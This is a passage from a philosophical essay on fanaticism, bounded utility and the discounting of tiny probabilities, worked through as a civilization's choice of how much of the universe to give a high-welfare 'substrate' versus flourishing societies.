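A civilization can accept Background Independence and still reject fanaticism, but Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about the past then leads to a different problem. The argument relies on Stochastic Dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level.

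Suppose the civilization thinks that a risky option, with a small probability ε of an enormous value V, is no better than a safe value v. It is also very unsure how much value the past contained. For any target for the universe's total value, the safe option makes the difference only if the past falls short by no more than v. If V is large enough, the risky option makes the difference with probability ε whenever the past falls short at all. If the civilization's uncertainty is spread widely enough, as in some distributions with very heavy tails, a shortfall of v or less is so unlikely that the risky option has the better chance of reaching any given target. By Stochastic Dominance, the civilization must then prefer the risky option.

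Suppose this uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilization that archaeologists know less about than Egypt. The decision-makers could spend years on excavations and find out exactly how much value it contained. They would then conclude, by Background Independence, that the risky option is no better than the safe one, whatever they found. They know this before they dig, yet until they dig they must judge the risky option better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

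### A small credence in fanaticism

Rejecting fanaticism may not keep a civilization from acting fanatically if it is unsure which moral view is correct. Beckstead and Thomas consider a civilization that maximizes expected utility and has some credence in several moral views, each of which also ranks options by expected utility. If every view counts A as at least as good as B, the civilization doesn't prefer B, and if at least one of those views also counts A as better, it prefers A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that its utility function has the form

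u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the moral views and all the weights α are positive. If every view agrees that more of a certain good is better, and one view sets no limit on its utility, then u has no limit either. A civilization could have 99% credence that value has a ceiling and still be fanatical because of the remaining 1%.

The argument doesn't depend on how a unit of value on one view compares with a unit on another, because any positive weight is enough. This limits what it shows about the remote case, where the size of the weight determines whether a prize of one billion is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas add that the result could be a reason not to use expected utility theory for moral uncertainty at all.

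### The intuitive cost

The most common objection to fanaticism is that it is very hard to believe. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) describes a choice between two options for all sentient life on Earth. The first guarantees hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness. The second gives a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better, and immediate annihilation otherwise. Fanaticism implies that the second option is better if the prize is good enough.

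Wilkinson shares the intuition against such gambles but doubts that it is reliable, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust a quick reaction to a one-in-a-million chance, but a weaker reason to dismiss the objection entirely, since many people still refuse the gamble when they understand exactly how small a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is.

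The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so they don't make enough choices for unlikely gambles to turn out well. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and that even fanatical choices eventually turn out well if enough people make them. This reply doesn't help much with the allocation of the universe, which is a single choice about a substrate whose weight is the same in every galaxy.

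A fanatical civilization might not build the substrate anyway. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of a huge finite good beats a guaranteed smaller good, the same chance of an infinite good must beat it too. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could use their resources to create an extremely good finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue even as each failure made them more confident that it was hopeless.

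### Gambles better than all their outcomes

Fanaticism also leads to inconsistent choices. A fanatic can always find a prize so great that a one-in-two chance of it is better than some sure good, then a second prize so great that a one-in-four chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers the nth prize with probability 1/2ⁿ is better than each of its possible outcomes. The St. Petersburg game is such a gamble for someone who maximizes expected value.

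Suppose a civilization that maximizes expected value can choose between two substrates whose weights depend on the same unknown fact. For each positive integer n, there is a probability of 1/2ⁿ that the basic substrate has a weight of 2ⁿ and the improved one has a weight of 2ⁿ + 1. If the civilization chooses the basic substrate, the choice is final. If it chooses the improved one, it will learn that substrate's weight and may then switch to a third substrate, whose weight is independent of the others and is 2ⁿ − 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ.

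The improved substrate will turn out to have some finite weight, so the civilization will switch to the third substrate, whose expected weight is infinite. The civilization can predict this switch, so choosing the improved substrate amounts to choosing the third, which is worse than the basic one by Stochastic Dominance. It therefore chooses the basic substrate, even though it would certainly have done better by choosing the improved one and keeping it.

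The civilization could avoid this by resolving never to switch, but it would then have to act against its own preferences once it knew the weight. It could also reply that no reasonable rule guarantees consistency when a gamble has infinitely many possible results. That reply is plausible, but it makes similar gambles harder for fanatics to use against their opponents, and Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley relies on such a gamble.

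Russell shows that the principle behind that argument, Negative Reflection, is incompatible with fanaticism. Under this principle, if A would be no better than B whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then A is no better than B now. Take two independent St. Petersburg gambles, one with slightly larger prizes than the other. The one with larger prizes is better by Stochastic Dominance. But whatever it pays will be finite, and so no better than the other gamble. Fanatics therefore also make judgments they know they would reject if they learned more, and the argument's premises contradict one another.

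Separability has a similar problem. Let W be a gamble that creates 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ, and let X and Y be gambles that depend on the result of W and a separate coin toss. X creates 1 life if the coin lands heads, and one life fewer than twice the result of W if it lands tails. Y does the same with heads and tails reversed. X therefore creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each number is one less than W creates with the same probability, so W is better than X, and for the same reason better than Y.

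By Separability, running W both nearby and in a distant galaxy is better than running X nearby and Y far away. But however the coins land, X and Y together create

1 + (2W − 1) = 2W

lives, exactly as many as the two copies of W. The first pair can't be better than the second, so Separability and Stochastic Dominance can't both be true if only the number of happy lives matters.

We can keep both principles if we deny that gains in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another. For example, adding more happy lives to a galaxy might eventually add almost no value. The natural models of this kind also imply that fanaticism is false.

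Fanatics can instead restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The restricted principle is compatible with Stochastic Dominance and still implies fanaticism, assuming that gains can make up for losses elsewhere. A restricted version of the learning principle, together with Background Independence and a few other assumptions, implies that either the positive or the negative version of fanaticism is true. Russell doubts that there is a good reason for these restrictions, since the idea that unaffected galaxies are irrelevant applies equally to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Russell concludes that it is too early to be confident in either side.

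### A cycle for the opponents of fanaticism

People who reject fanaticism often want to make a broader claim than that a long shot can be worse than a sure thing. Tarsney points out that real choices usually involve slightly changing a probability that is already substantial. For instance, a civilization might have a 50% chance of surviving and be able to raise it very slightly. Someone who refuses to sacrifice a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a great future would presumably also refuse to sacrifice it for a tiny increase in a 50% chance of one.

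General anti-fanaticism extends the refusal to all such cases. It says that there is some improvement and some small probability such that a rational person always prefers making the improvement for certain to shifting that much probability, or less, from one outcome to another, however much better the second outcome is. Tarsney proves that this conflicts with three premises:

- **Acyclicity.** If you prefer B to A, C to B, and so on to the end of a series, you should not prefer A to the last option.
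- **Minimal Dominance.** You should prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse outcome for certain.
- **No Best Outcome.** Every outcome could be at least slightly better.

To show the cycle in a short example, we set the small probability at one third, which is unrealistically high. The improvement is one more galaxy of flourishing societies. The table gives the number of such galaxies in three equally likely situations.

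| Plan | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the starting point is 0, 4 and 4 galaxies in three equally likely situations. Plan A raises the 0 to 4, which shifts a third of the probability from the worse outcome to the better one. Plan B adds one galaxy in every situation, and the anti-fanatic prefers it. If the starting point is instead 1, 1 and 5, plan B raises the second number to 5 and plan C adds one galaxy in every situation, so the anti-fanatic prefers C to B. If it is 2, 2 and 2, plan C raises the third number to 6 and plan D adds one galaxy in every situation, so the anti-fanatic prefers D to C. But D guarantees three galaxies and A guarantees four, so by Minimal Dominance the anti-fanatic also prefers A to D.

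With a threshold of one in a million, the cycle would have about a million steps. Tarsney accepts that a cycle this long is less troubling, because it would be hard to exploit, but still regards giving up acyclicity as a very serious drawback. Some versions of quantile discounting, a way of ignoring small probabilities, allow such cycles. Most other opponents of fanaticism have to admit that a tiny shift in probability can sometimes be worth more than a sure improvement. Tarsney suggests that they allow incomplete preferences, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

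### If value has a physical limit

If physics limits how much value the universe can contain, fanaticism does not hold for the futures a civilization could bring about. If the maximum weight were one billion, for example, no substrate would be good enough to justify giving up flourishing societies for a one-in-a-trillion chance. But the remote case needs a weight of only one billion, so this limit would not change the maximizer's choice there.

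The limit greatly weakens the argument from a chain of small trades. If each trade multiplies the weight by ten and lowers the probability by 1%, the weight reaches one billion after nine trades, when the probability is still 91%. The chain then gives no reason to accept a one-in-a-million chance of the same weight. To reach that chance through 1% reductions, the civilization would have to accept a weight increase of only about 1.5% per trade, which someone slightly averse to risk could reasonably refuse.

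The limit also removes some of the objections to fanaticism, because St. Petersburg gambles need prizes that grow forever. But it doesn't remove the cycle. With an improvement of one galaxy and a threshold of one in a million, the best outcome in the cycle contains about two million galaxies of flourishing societies, out of about 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. An anti-fanatic could block the cycle only by choosing an improvement of more than about 10,000 galaxies.

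Separability still supports the maximizer's verdict in the remote case, even if we apply it only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Suppose plan A creates slightly more than 1 unit of value if a fair coin lands heads, and plan B creates 1 unit if it lands tails. Plan A is better because it offers the same chance of more value. Now suppose an unreachable galaxy contains 1 unit if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Counting the galaxy, plan A gives a 50% chance of slightly more than 2 units, and plan B gives 1 unit for certain. Separability implies that plan A is still better, because neither plan affects the galaxy.

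The civilization can repeat this reasoning, each time halving the probability and slightly more than doubling the value. After twenty rounds, it has to prefer a chance of just under one in a million of getting slightly more than 1,048,576 units to a sure 1. The remote case offers a slightly higher chance of almost a thousand times that value. In the moderate case, five rounds are enough. In the suffering case, a similar chain of losses leads to an empty universe.

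None of these steps requires an infinite gamble or a weight above one billion. A civilization that prefers the flourishing societies in the remote case must therefore reject Stochastic Dominance, reject transitivity, deny that value in one galaxy can make up for value lost in another, or let its choice depend on galaxies it can never affect.

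## Setting a limit on value

If the civilization accepts a ceiling on value, it can deny that value gained in one galaxy always makes up for value lost in another. It can then turn down a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however great, and still maximize an expectation. How much difference the ceiling makes depends on what it applies to.

The limit could apply to the weight of a single mind or, more exactly, to the value that one unit of resources can produce. Physics probably imposes such a limit, but a limit of one billion or more changes nothing in the remote case, because the second galaxy of substrate still adds as much value as the first.

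Alternatively, the total value of a world could have a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a family of such theories called bounded total utilitarianism. They add up everyone's well-being, then apply a function that always increases but never passes a fixed limit. More well-being always makes the world better, but each additional galaxy of it adds less value. A universe of substrate with a weight of one billion might then be only slightly better than a universe of flourishing societies, even if the civilization were certain to get it.

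Alternatively, the ceiling could apply only to utility, the number that the civilization uses to rank gambles. Beckstead and Thomas point out that utility can have a limit even if value has none. The universe of substrate would then still be a billion times as good, but the civilization would be too averse to risk to give up much for a small chance of it.

A limit on value and a limit on utility lead to the same choices if the function f is the same, because the civilization maximizes the expectation of f either way. They need different defences because the first is a claim about what is good and the second is a claim about how much risk to take. If we define amounts of value through gambles, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, the distinction disappears.

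*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the appeal of a limit on value with "Common-sense utopia", a society of a hundred billion very happy people who are free, peaceful and surrounded by restored nature. This society seems to have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. Few people would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

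### How much the substrate gets

A convenient function with an upper limit is

f(v) = 1 − exp(−v/K),

where v is the value of the universe in the original model. An empty universe has a utility of 0, and utility approaches 1 as v increases. The constant K determines how quickly. If K is 1, a universe of flourishing societies already has about 63% of the greatest possible utility.

Suppose the civilization has credence p that the substrate has a large weight W, and otherwise thinks it almost worthless. Moving a little more of the universe to the substrate gains about W per unit if the weight is high and loses about 1 per unit if it is low. The civilization should keep moving resources until the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

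pW exp(−(1 + xW)/K) = (1 − p) exp(−(1 − x)/K).

When W is large, this gives

x ≈ (K/W) ln(pW/(1 − p)).

With K = 1, the best share in the remote case is about 7 billionths of the affectable universe, or roughly 140 of its 20 billion galaxies. If the weight is one billion, those 140 galaxies are worth about seven universes of flourishing societies, which brings utility to within 0.04% of its limit. If not, the civilization has lost almost nothing. In the moderate case, the best share is about 0.06%, or 12.5 million galaxies.

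The limit doesn't change the condition for giving the substrate anything. For very small shares, f is almost a straight line, so the civilization should still create some substrate whenever the substrate's expected weight is above 1. But with the limit, the civilization stops creating it after a few galaxies.

More extreme estimates of the weight eventually reduce the substrate's share. If the weight in the remote case were one trillion instead of one billion, the civilization would need only about a quarter of one galaxy. With K = 1 and a credence of one in a million, no weight would justify a share above about 4 in 10 million. With a credence of 5%, the maximum share is about 2%. Ever more extreme hypotheses about the weight therefore can't justify devoting the whole universe to the substrate.

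However, these results depend on K. The substrate gets everything if K is above about 1.4 × 10⁸ in the remote case, or about 1,600 in the moderate case. To choose K, a civilization could ask what chance of a universe of unlimited value, with an empty universe otherwise, would be worth as much as a guaranteed universe of flourishing societies. This chance is 1 − exp(−1/K), or about 1/K when K is large.

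| K | Chance worth as much as the guarantee | Substrate's share, remote case | Substrate's share, moderate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.0000007% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0007% | 63% |
| 1 million | one in a million | 0.7% | 100% |
| 100 million | one in 100 million | 69% | 100% |

With K = 1, the civilization is therefore very cautious and would refuse a 60% chance of a universe a billion times as good as the guaranteed one. With K = 1,000, its attitude to gambles is more ordinary, but the substrate gets most of the universe in the moderate case. A limit on value restricts the substrate's share in both cases only if the limit is quite low.

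The intuition about Common-sense utopia suggests a very low limit. If no future is good enough to justify giving up that society for a 0.1% chance of it, then the society must have at least 0.1% of the greatest possible utility, so K is at most about 1,000 such societies. If each of the 10²² accessible star systems could support one, K would be at most 10⁻¹⁹ in the units of the table. Even a universe of nearly worthless substrate, which would be as good as 10¹⁹ such societies, would then have almost the greatest possible utility. The civilization would still prefer flourishing societies, but choosing them would add almost no utility.

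*Beyond Existential Risk* identifies a similar difficulty for anyone who uses a limit to argue that humanity's survival matters far more than how well things go afterwards. The limit has to be low enough that most surviving civilizations come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already.

The civilization may also be unsure whether there is a limit. Suppose it ranks allocations by a weighted average of two utility functions, one with the limit at K = 1 and one equal to value itself. The two functions assign the same utility to a small improvement to an empty universe. In the remote case, the substrate gets everything if the unlimited function has a weight of at least 0.1%.

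But this depends on how the civilization compares the two functions, and there may be no correct scale for doing so. If it rescales them so that the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same under both, and gives them equal weight, the substrate again gets only about 7 billionths.

### What exists in unreachable galaxies

Utility is supposed to depend on the value of the whole world, including background value, which is the value elsewhere in space and time that the choice doesn't affect. If B is this background value, measured in reachable universes full of flourishing societies, then the total is B + v, and what the civilization should do may depend on B.

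A different function with the same limits shows how much this can matter:

f(v) = v/(v + K).

Its slope is K/(v + K)², so setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss now involves a square root. The best share is approximately

x ≈ (B + K + 1)(R − 1)/W, where R = √(pW/(1 − p)),

up to a maximum of 100%. With K = 1 and no background value, the substrate gets about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the universe in the remote case. The share then grows in proportion to B + 2.

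| Background value | Substrate's share, remote case | Substrate's share, moderate case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000006% | 0.4% |
| 150 | 0.0005% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 100% |
| 1 million | 3% | 100% |
| above about 33 million | 100% | 100% |

If the rest of the world already contains an enormous amount of value, even a large addition changes the total by only a small proportion, and the function f that limits value is almost linear over such small changes. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this to argue that people who accept a limit may in practice have to act much like people who don't.

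Background values of this size are possible. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) cites evidence that the whole universe is at least about 154 times as large as the part we can reach. If flourishing societies filled the rest, B would be at least 153. The size of the universe has no known upper limit, so B could also be far above 33 million. But if nobody lives elsewhere, B is close to zero. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹⁷ animals with welfare have lived on Earth, but their number is negligible compared with a universe full of societies. The best use of our galaxies would therefore depend mostly on whether aliens exist and how well they live.

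The exponential function avoids this problem. Adding B to the value of every outcome gives

1 − exp(−(B + v)/K) = 1 − exp(−B/K) exp(−v/K).

The background multiplies every difference in utility by the same positive number, exp(−B/K), so it never changes which option is better. Only linear and exponential functions have this property. In the remote case with K = 1, the substrate gets 7 billionths of the universe whether the rest of the world is empty or full of bliss. The argument from large backgrounds in *Beyond Existential Risk* fails here, because an exponential is nearly linear only over changes that are small compared with K, however large the total is.

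The exponential function still violates separability, the principle that unaffected events never change which option is better. This is because the value of the background and the value of the civilization's choice may depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose aliens in unreachable galaxies have already built 140 galaxies of substrate. These add about seven to the background value if the substrate has its high weight, and almost nothing otherwise. The best share of resources for our civilization to devote to substrate then falls from 7 billionths to zero, because the aliens have already built as much as it would have. This dependence is hard to rule out, since the substrate's weight is the same in every galaxy.

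**Limits on the value of numbers.** Variable value views limit the value of population size. They calculate a world's value by multiplying its average welfare by a function of its population that has an upper limit. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the background population is large enough, these views rank options almost exactly as a simpler theory does, in which each additional being contributes its own welfare minus the average welfare of the background population.

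This could make a substrate of tiny minds worthless. Suppose one person has a lifetime welfare of 100, and the same resources could support a trillion tiny minds with a welfare of 0.1 each. The substrate then has a weight of one billion. If the background average is 1, each tiny mind contributes −0.9, and creating the substrate is very bad. But if it is 0.01, each contributes 0.09, and the substrate's weight is still about 900 million.

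Tarsney and Thomas consider it plausible that most background lives are those of small animals that die young, in which case the average would be close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. Most could also plausibly belong to advanced alien civilizations, in which case the average could be almost anything. Their result requires a background population much larger than the one the civilization could create, which is hard to satisfy for a substrate that contains a trillion minds for every person.

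**Counting only what we can affect.** To avoid these complications, someone could apply the limit only to the part of the world that lies in the civilization's future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better and can set people with identical values against each other. In their example, two people each want the highest average welfare among everyone who lives from the time they make their own choice onwards.

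A chooses first, between creating someone with welfare 0 who dies before B's choice and someone with welfare −1 who lives after it. B then chooses between creating three people with welfare 5 and one person with welfare 6. If A creates the person with welfare 0, B no longer counts that person and creates the one with welfare 6, for an average of 3 by A's count. If A creates the person with welfare −1, B creates the three people because that gives the higher average, 3.5. A therefore creates the suffering person. Both would have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by the three people, which averages 3.75 by A's count and 5 by B's.

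### Whether bad outcomes have a limit too

The exponential function has no lower limit, so it does not cap the losses if the machinery suffers. In that case, if the civilization settles a share y, the universe is worth about −1,000,000,000y. Settling even a small share has negative expected value, and the function gives large losses more than proportional weight, so the best share is zero for every K.

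A limit on good outcomes alone therefore makes the civilization more cautious about unlikely harms than a maximizer of expected value. Suppose its credence in the suffering falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. A maximizer would then settle the whole universe, because the expected harm is only a thousandth of the expected benefit. With the exponential function and K = 1, the civilization would settle only about 7 billionths of the universe. It would settle everything only if its credence had more than 400 million zeros after the decimal point.

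The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(v), is close to v when v is small, approaches 1 for very good outcomes, and approaches −1 for very bad ones. In the suffering case, settling everything has an expected utility of about 0.76, because the terrible outcome can subtract only about two millionths, so the civilization settles the whole universe.

| Function | Remote case | Moderate case | Suffering case |
|---|---|---|---|
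| No limit | 100% substrate | 100% substrate | 0% settled |
| Upper limit only, 1 − exp(−v) | 7 billionths substrate | 0.06% substrate | 0% settled |
| Upper and lower limits, tanh(v) | 4 billionths substrate | 0.03% substrate | 100% settled |

With the lower limit, however, settling less than about a millionth of the universe is worse than settling none of it. The first few galaxies account for nearly all of the possible loss in utility, because even a little suffering in the machinery would be almost as bad as anything can be. After that, the civilization can add billions of galaxies of possible torment while barely reducing utility any further.

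*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a lower limit with an example called "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is coming, and a decision-maker could create a technology that might painlessly end civilization before this future begins. If the technology fails, the same future arrives with ten times as many victims.

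It is at least fairly plausible that a hell with ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad, so that a technology that offers a chance of escaping the smaller hell but creates the larger one if it fails is worth creating only if its chance of failure is below 10%. If utility has a lower limit, the larger hell can't always be ten times as bad. If the smaller hell were already 99% as bad as the limit allows, the decision-maker should accept a 98% chance of the larger one for a 2% chance of escape.

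But an upper limit without a lower one leads to a bleak conclusion. If Common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, nothing the civilization could do with its 10²² star systems would be much better than that single society. Its worst possible outcome would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the upper limit is above it. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, anyone who gives that outcome a probability above one in 10²² must conclude that humanity's survival has negative expected value.

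A compromise is to set the lower limit much further from zero than the upper one. Suppose good outcomes follow tanh(v) and bad outcomes can go down to −L. In the suffering case, the civilization settles everything if L is below about 760,000 and nothing if it is above. People who agree that suffering matters more than happiness could easily disagree about whether L is 1,000 or one billion, and nobody has proposed a way to measure L.

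Background value also affects what the civilization should do when there are two limits. If the rest of the world contains more than about seven universes' worth of flourishing societies, tanh is so close to its upper limit that the civilization adds almost nothing by settling its own universe. A terrible outcome, though unlikely, could still bring utility down from nearly 1 to nearly −1, so the civilization should leave its universe empty. If the whole universe is 154 times the size of the reachable part, flourishing societies in just 5% of the rest would be enough for this to happen.

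### Extreme caution near the limit

A limit can also lead to strange choices when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin, on the assumption that 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to the limit:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

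The additional happy years in gamble B add almost no value, and can matter less than one second of misery. A person who accepts the limit may therefore have to prefer gamble A, even though gamble B offers a 50% chance of vastly more happiness with only a trivial downside.

The same thing can happen to a civilization that uses the exponential function with K = 1. Suppose its universe will be worth 20 if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. It could raise the value for heads from 20 to one billion by giving up 200 of its 20 billion galaxies if the coin lands tails. Under this function it should refuse, because the whole increase is worth only about 110 galaxies of flourishing societies. Caution about one-in-a-million chances might be reasonable, but caution this extreme about a coin toss is much harder to defend.

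A limit can even make very unlikely possibilities more important. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was excellent in the past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. The utopia can choose an option that benefits everyone alive if the historians are right, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. With a limit, the second option can be better, because extra happiness matters much more in a world that has had little of it.

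Suppose, for example, that the past is worth 20 if the historians are right and 0 if they are wrong, and that the probability they are wrong is one in a million. One plan adds 1 if they are right, and a second adds 0.01 if they are wrong. With the exponential function and K = 1, the second plan has about eight times the expected benefit of the first. A maximizer of expected value would prefer the first plan, because its expected value is 100 million times higher.

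In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks but excludes the most thorough forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. A civilization that maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function won't trade a guaranteed good future for a small enough chance of a better one. But it can't satisfy general anti-fanaticism, the broader requirement that a large enough sure improvement always beats a small enough shift in probability. That requirement leads to circular preferences, which are impossible for anyone who ranks options by a single number.

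The civilization could give more weight to a small shift in probability than a maximizer of expected value would. Suppose its future will almost certainly be worth 20, but there is a one-in-a-million risk that it will be worth 0. The civilization can either halve this risk or add 200 million galaxies of flourishing societies to whichever future occurs. A maximizer of expected value would add the galaxies, which would raise expected value about 1,000 times as much as halving the risk would. With the exponential function and K = 1, halving the risk is about 50 times as good as adding the galaxies, because the galaxies would almost certainly go to a future whose value is already close to the limit.

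The civilization could escape this by treating some future as perfect, so that no improvement to it counts. It would then have to be indifferent between a perfect future and the same future with more happy people.

If Tarsney is right that rationality allows a range of attitudes, rationality alone may not settle whether K should be 1 or 200 million. In the remote case, that choice determines whether the substrate gets 140 galaxies or all of them.

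### Diminishing weight for each group

Another way to protect human-like societies is to let the value of welfare diminish separately for each group of beings. Ordinary prioritarianism gives less weight to extra welfare the better off an individual already is. This wouldn't prevent the substrate from replacing everyone else, because a civilization could keep creating new minds, each of which would count in full. Group prioritarianism instead applies the diminishing weight to the total welfare of each group. If the substrate and the flourishing societies are separate groups, the value of the universe is

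g(wx) + g(1 − x),

where g rises more and more slowly. When one group already has an enormous amount of welfare, giving the next galaxy to the other can do more good, even though it produces less welfare.

If g is the square root and the civilization knows that the substrate's weight is 1,000, the best division gives the substrate about 99.9% of the universe. If the civilization is uncertain about the weight, the substrate's best share is s²/(1 + s²), where s is the expected square root of the weight. This share is about 0.4% in the remote case and 96% in the moderate case. If g is the logarithm, the substrate gets half of the universe in both cases, because its weight adds the same amount to the total however the civilization divides the resources. In the remote case, the civilization would give up half of its universe to a substrate that it is almost certain is nearly worthless.

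Neither function has an upper limit, and neither works for negative welfare, so they can't be used in the suffering case. If g is the exponential function with K = 1, the substrate gets about 8 billionths of the universe in the remote case and 0.07% in the moderate case, almost the same as with a limit on the total. In the suffering case, the civilization again settles nothing.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a group. If all minds belong to one group, dividing resources between humans and the substrate has no special value. If every mind is its own group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. With the square root, if the substrate were divided into 1,000 equally efficient kinds and each counted as a group, its total share in the remote case would rise from 0.4% to 80%.

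Group prioritarians can avoid rewarding the creation of new groups by holding that worlds with different groups are incomparable, so that adding a group makes the world neither better nor worse. A civilization that hadn't yet built any substrate would then have no reason to build any. But the same principle implies that a society doesn't make the world worse when it creates a new group by oppressing some of its members.

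## Ignoring very small probabilities

A ceiling on value makes a civilization cautious about coin tosses as well as about one-in-a-million chances. If only the tiny probabilities seem objectionable, it is more direct to leave value unlimited and ignore those probabilities.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces the idea to a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli tried to solve the St. Petersburg game by arguing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which is a risk that reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's risk of dying within a day.

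Two philosophers have recently revived the proposal. Nicholas Smith (2014) argues that people may rationally ignore small enough probabilities but don't have to, while Bradley Monton (2019) argues that they should. Monton thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person. He suggests about one in 2 quadrillion, somewhat less than the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.

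In the remote case, the allocation depends on which of these thresholds the civilization uses. With Buffon's or Condorcet's, it ignores its one-in-a-million credence and builds flourishing societies. With Monton's, the substrate still gets the whole universe, because that credence is about 2 billion times the threshold.

### Four forms of discounting

The civilization also has to decide what to compare with the threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the main possibilities are:

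- State discounting: ignore every state of the world with a probability below one in 10,000, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and maximize expected value.
- Outcome discounting: first add together the probabilities of all the states that lead to the same outcome, then ignore every outcome whose total is below one in 10,000.
- Tail discounting: arrange an option's outcomes from worst to best, cut a probability of one in 10,000 from each end, and average the rest. If an outcome lies across a cut, remove only part of its probability.
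- Quantile discounting: arrange the outcomes of two options from worst to best and compare them point by point. If one option is ahead over less than one 10,000th of the range, and the other is ahead over more than some second threshold, the other is better, however large the differences are.

All four lead to the same choices in the three cases. In the remote case, ignoring the one-in-a-million credence leaves the substrate with a weight of 0.001, so it gets nothing. In the suffering case, the civilization settles the whole universe because it ignores the chance that the machinery suffers. In the moderate case, the 5% credence is 500 times the threshold. Tail discounting lowers the substrate's expected weight only from about 500 to 499, so the substrate gets everything. Quantile discounting does not settle the choice in this case, because each option is better over a substantial part of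 the range. A civilization that then falls back on expected value also chooses the substrate.

None of these ways of ignoring small probabilities leads the civilization to split its resources. Under tail discounting, for example, the best outcomes for any share above zero are those in which the weight is highest, so the civilization ignores the same possibilities whatever the share. The value of the universe is therefore still linear in the share x, and the best share is still either 100% or zero.

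Discounting therefore changes only the credence at which the allocation switches. If the substrate's possible weight is one billion, a maximizer of expected value switches to the substrate when its credence in that weight passes about one in a billion. With tail discounting, it switches just above one in 10,000. At exactly one in 10,000 the substrate gets nothing, and raising the credence by one in a billion gives it the whole universe.

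Someone who spreads their credence smoothly over many weights gets even less protection. State and outcome discounting don't work for a lognormal distribution, since each exact weight has a probability of zero. Tail discounting can be applied but changes little. The table uses the lognormal distributions with a median weight of 1 and cuts a probability of one in 10,000 from each end.

| Standard deviation | Expected weight | Expected weight after the cuts |
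|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | about 14 | about 13 |
| Factor of 100 | about 40,000 | about 7,600 |
| Factor of 1,000 | about 23 billion | about 16 million |

The substrate gets everything in each row. A larger threshold wouldn't change this, because for every weight of 1/k that survives the cuts, an equally likely weight of k also survives, and the two average more than 1. Flourishing societies can get the resources only if the median weight is well below 1. With a standard deviation of a factor of 100, the median would have to be below about 1/7,600, compared with 1/40,000 without discounting.

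### Counting theories one at a time

State and outcome discounting also depend on how finely the civilization divides up the possibilities. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen uses the example of Ord's estimate that there is a one in 30 risk of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe within a century. The risk that this happens between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the risk for every other hour. If we spread Ord's estimate evenly, each hour's share is about one in 26 million. Someone who ignored each hour's risk separately would ignore the whole risk.

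The same thing can happen with moral weight. Suppose 1,000 theories of consciousness each imply a slightly different weight for the substrate, between 0.95 and 1.05 billion, and the civilization gives each theory a credence of one in a million. Together they have a credence of 0.1%, ten times the threshold. But each theory is a separate state with its own outcome, so under state or outcome discounting the civilization ignores all 1,000 and gives the substrate no resources. If every theory implied a weight of exactly one billion, they would share an outcome, and under outcome discounting the civilization would give the substrate all its resources.

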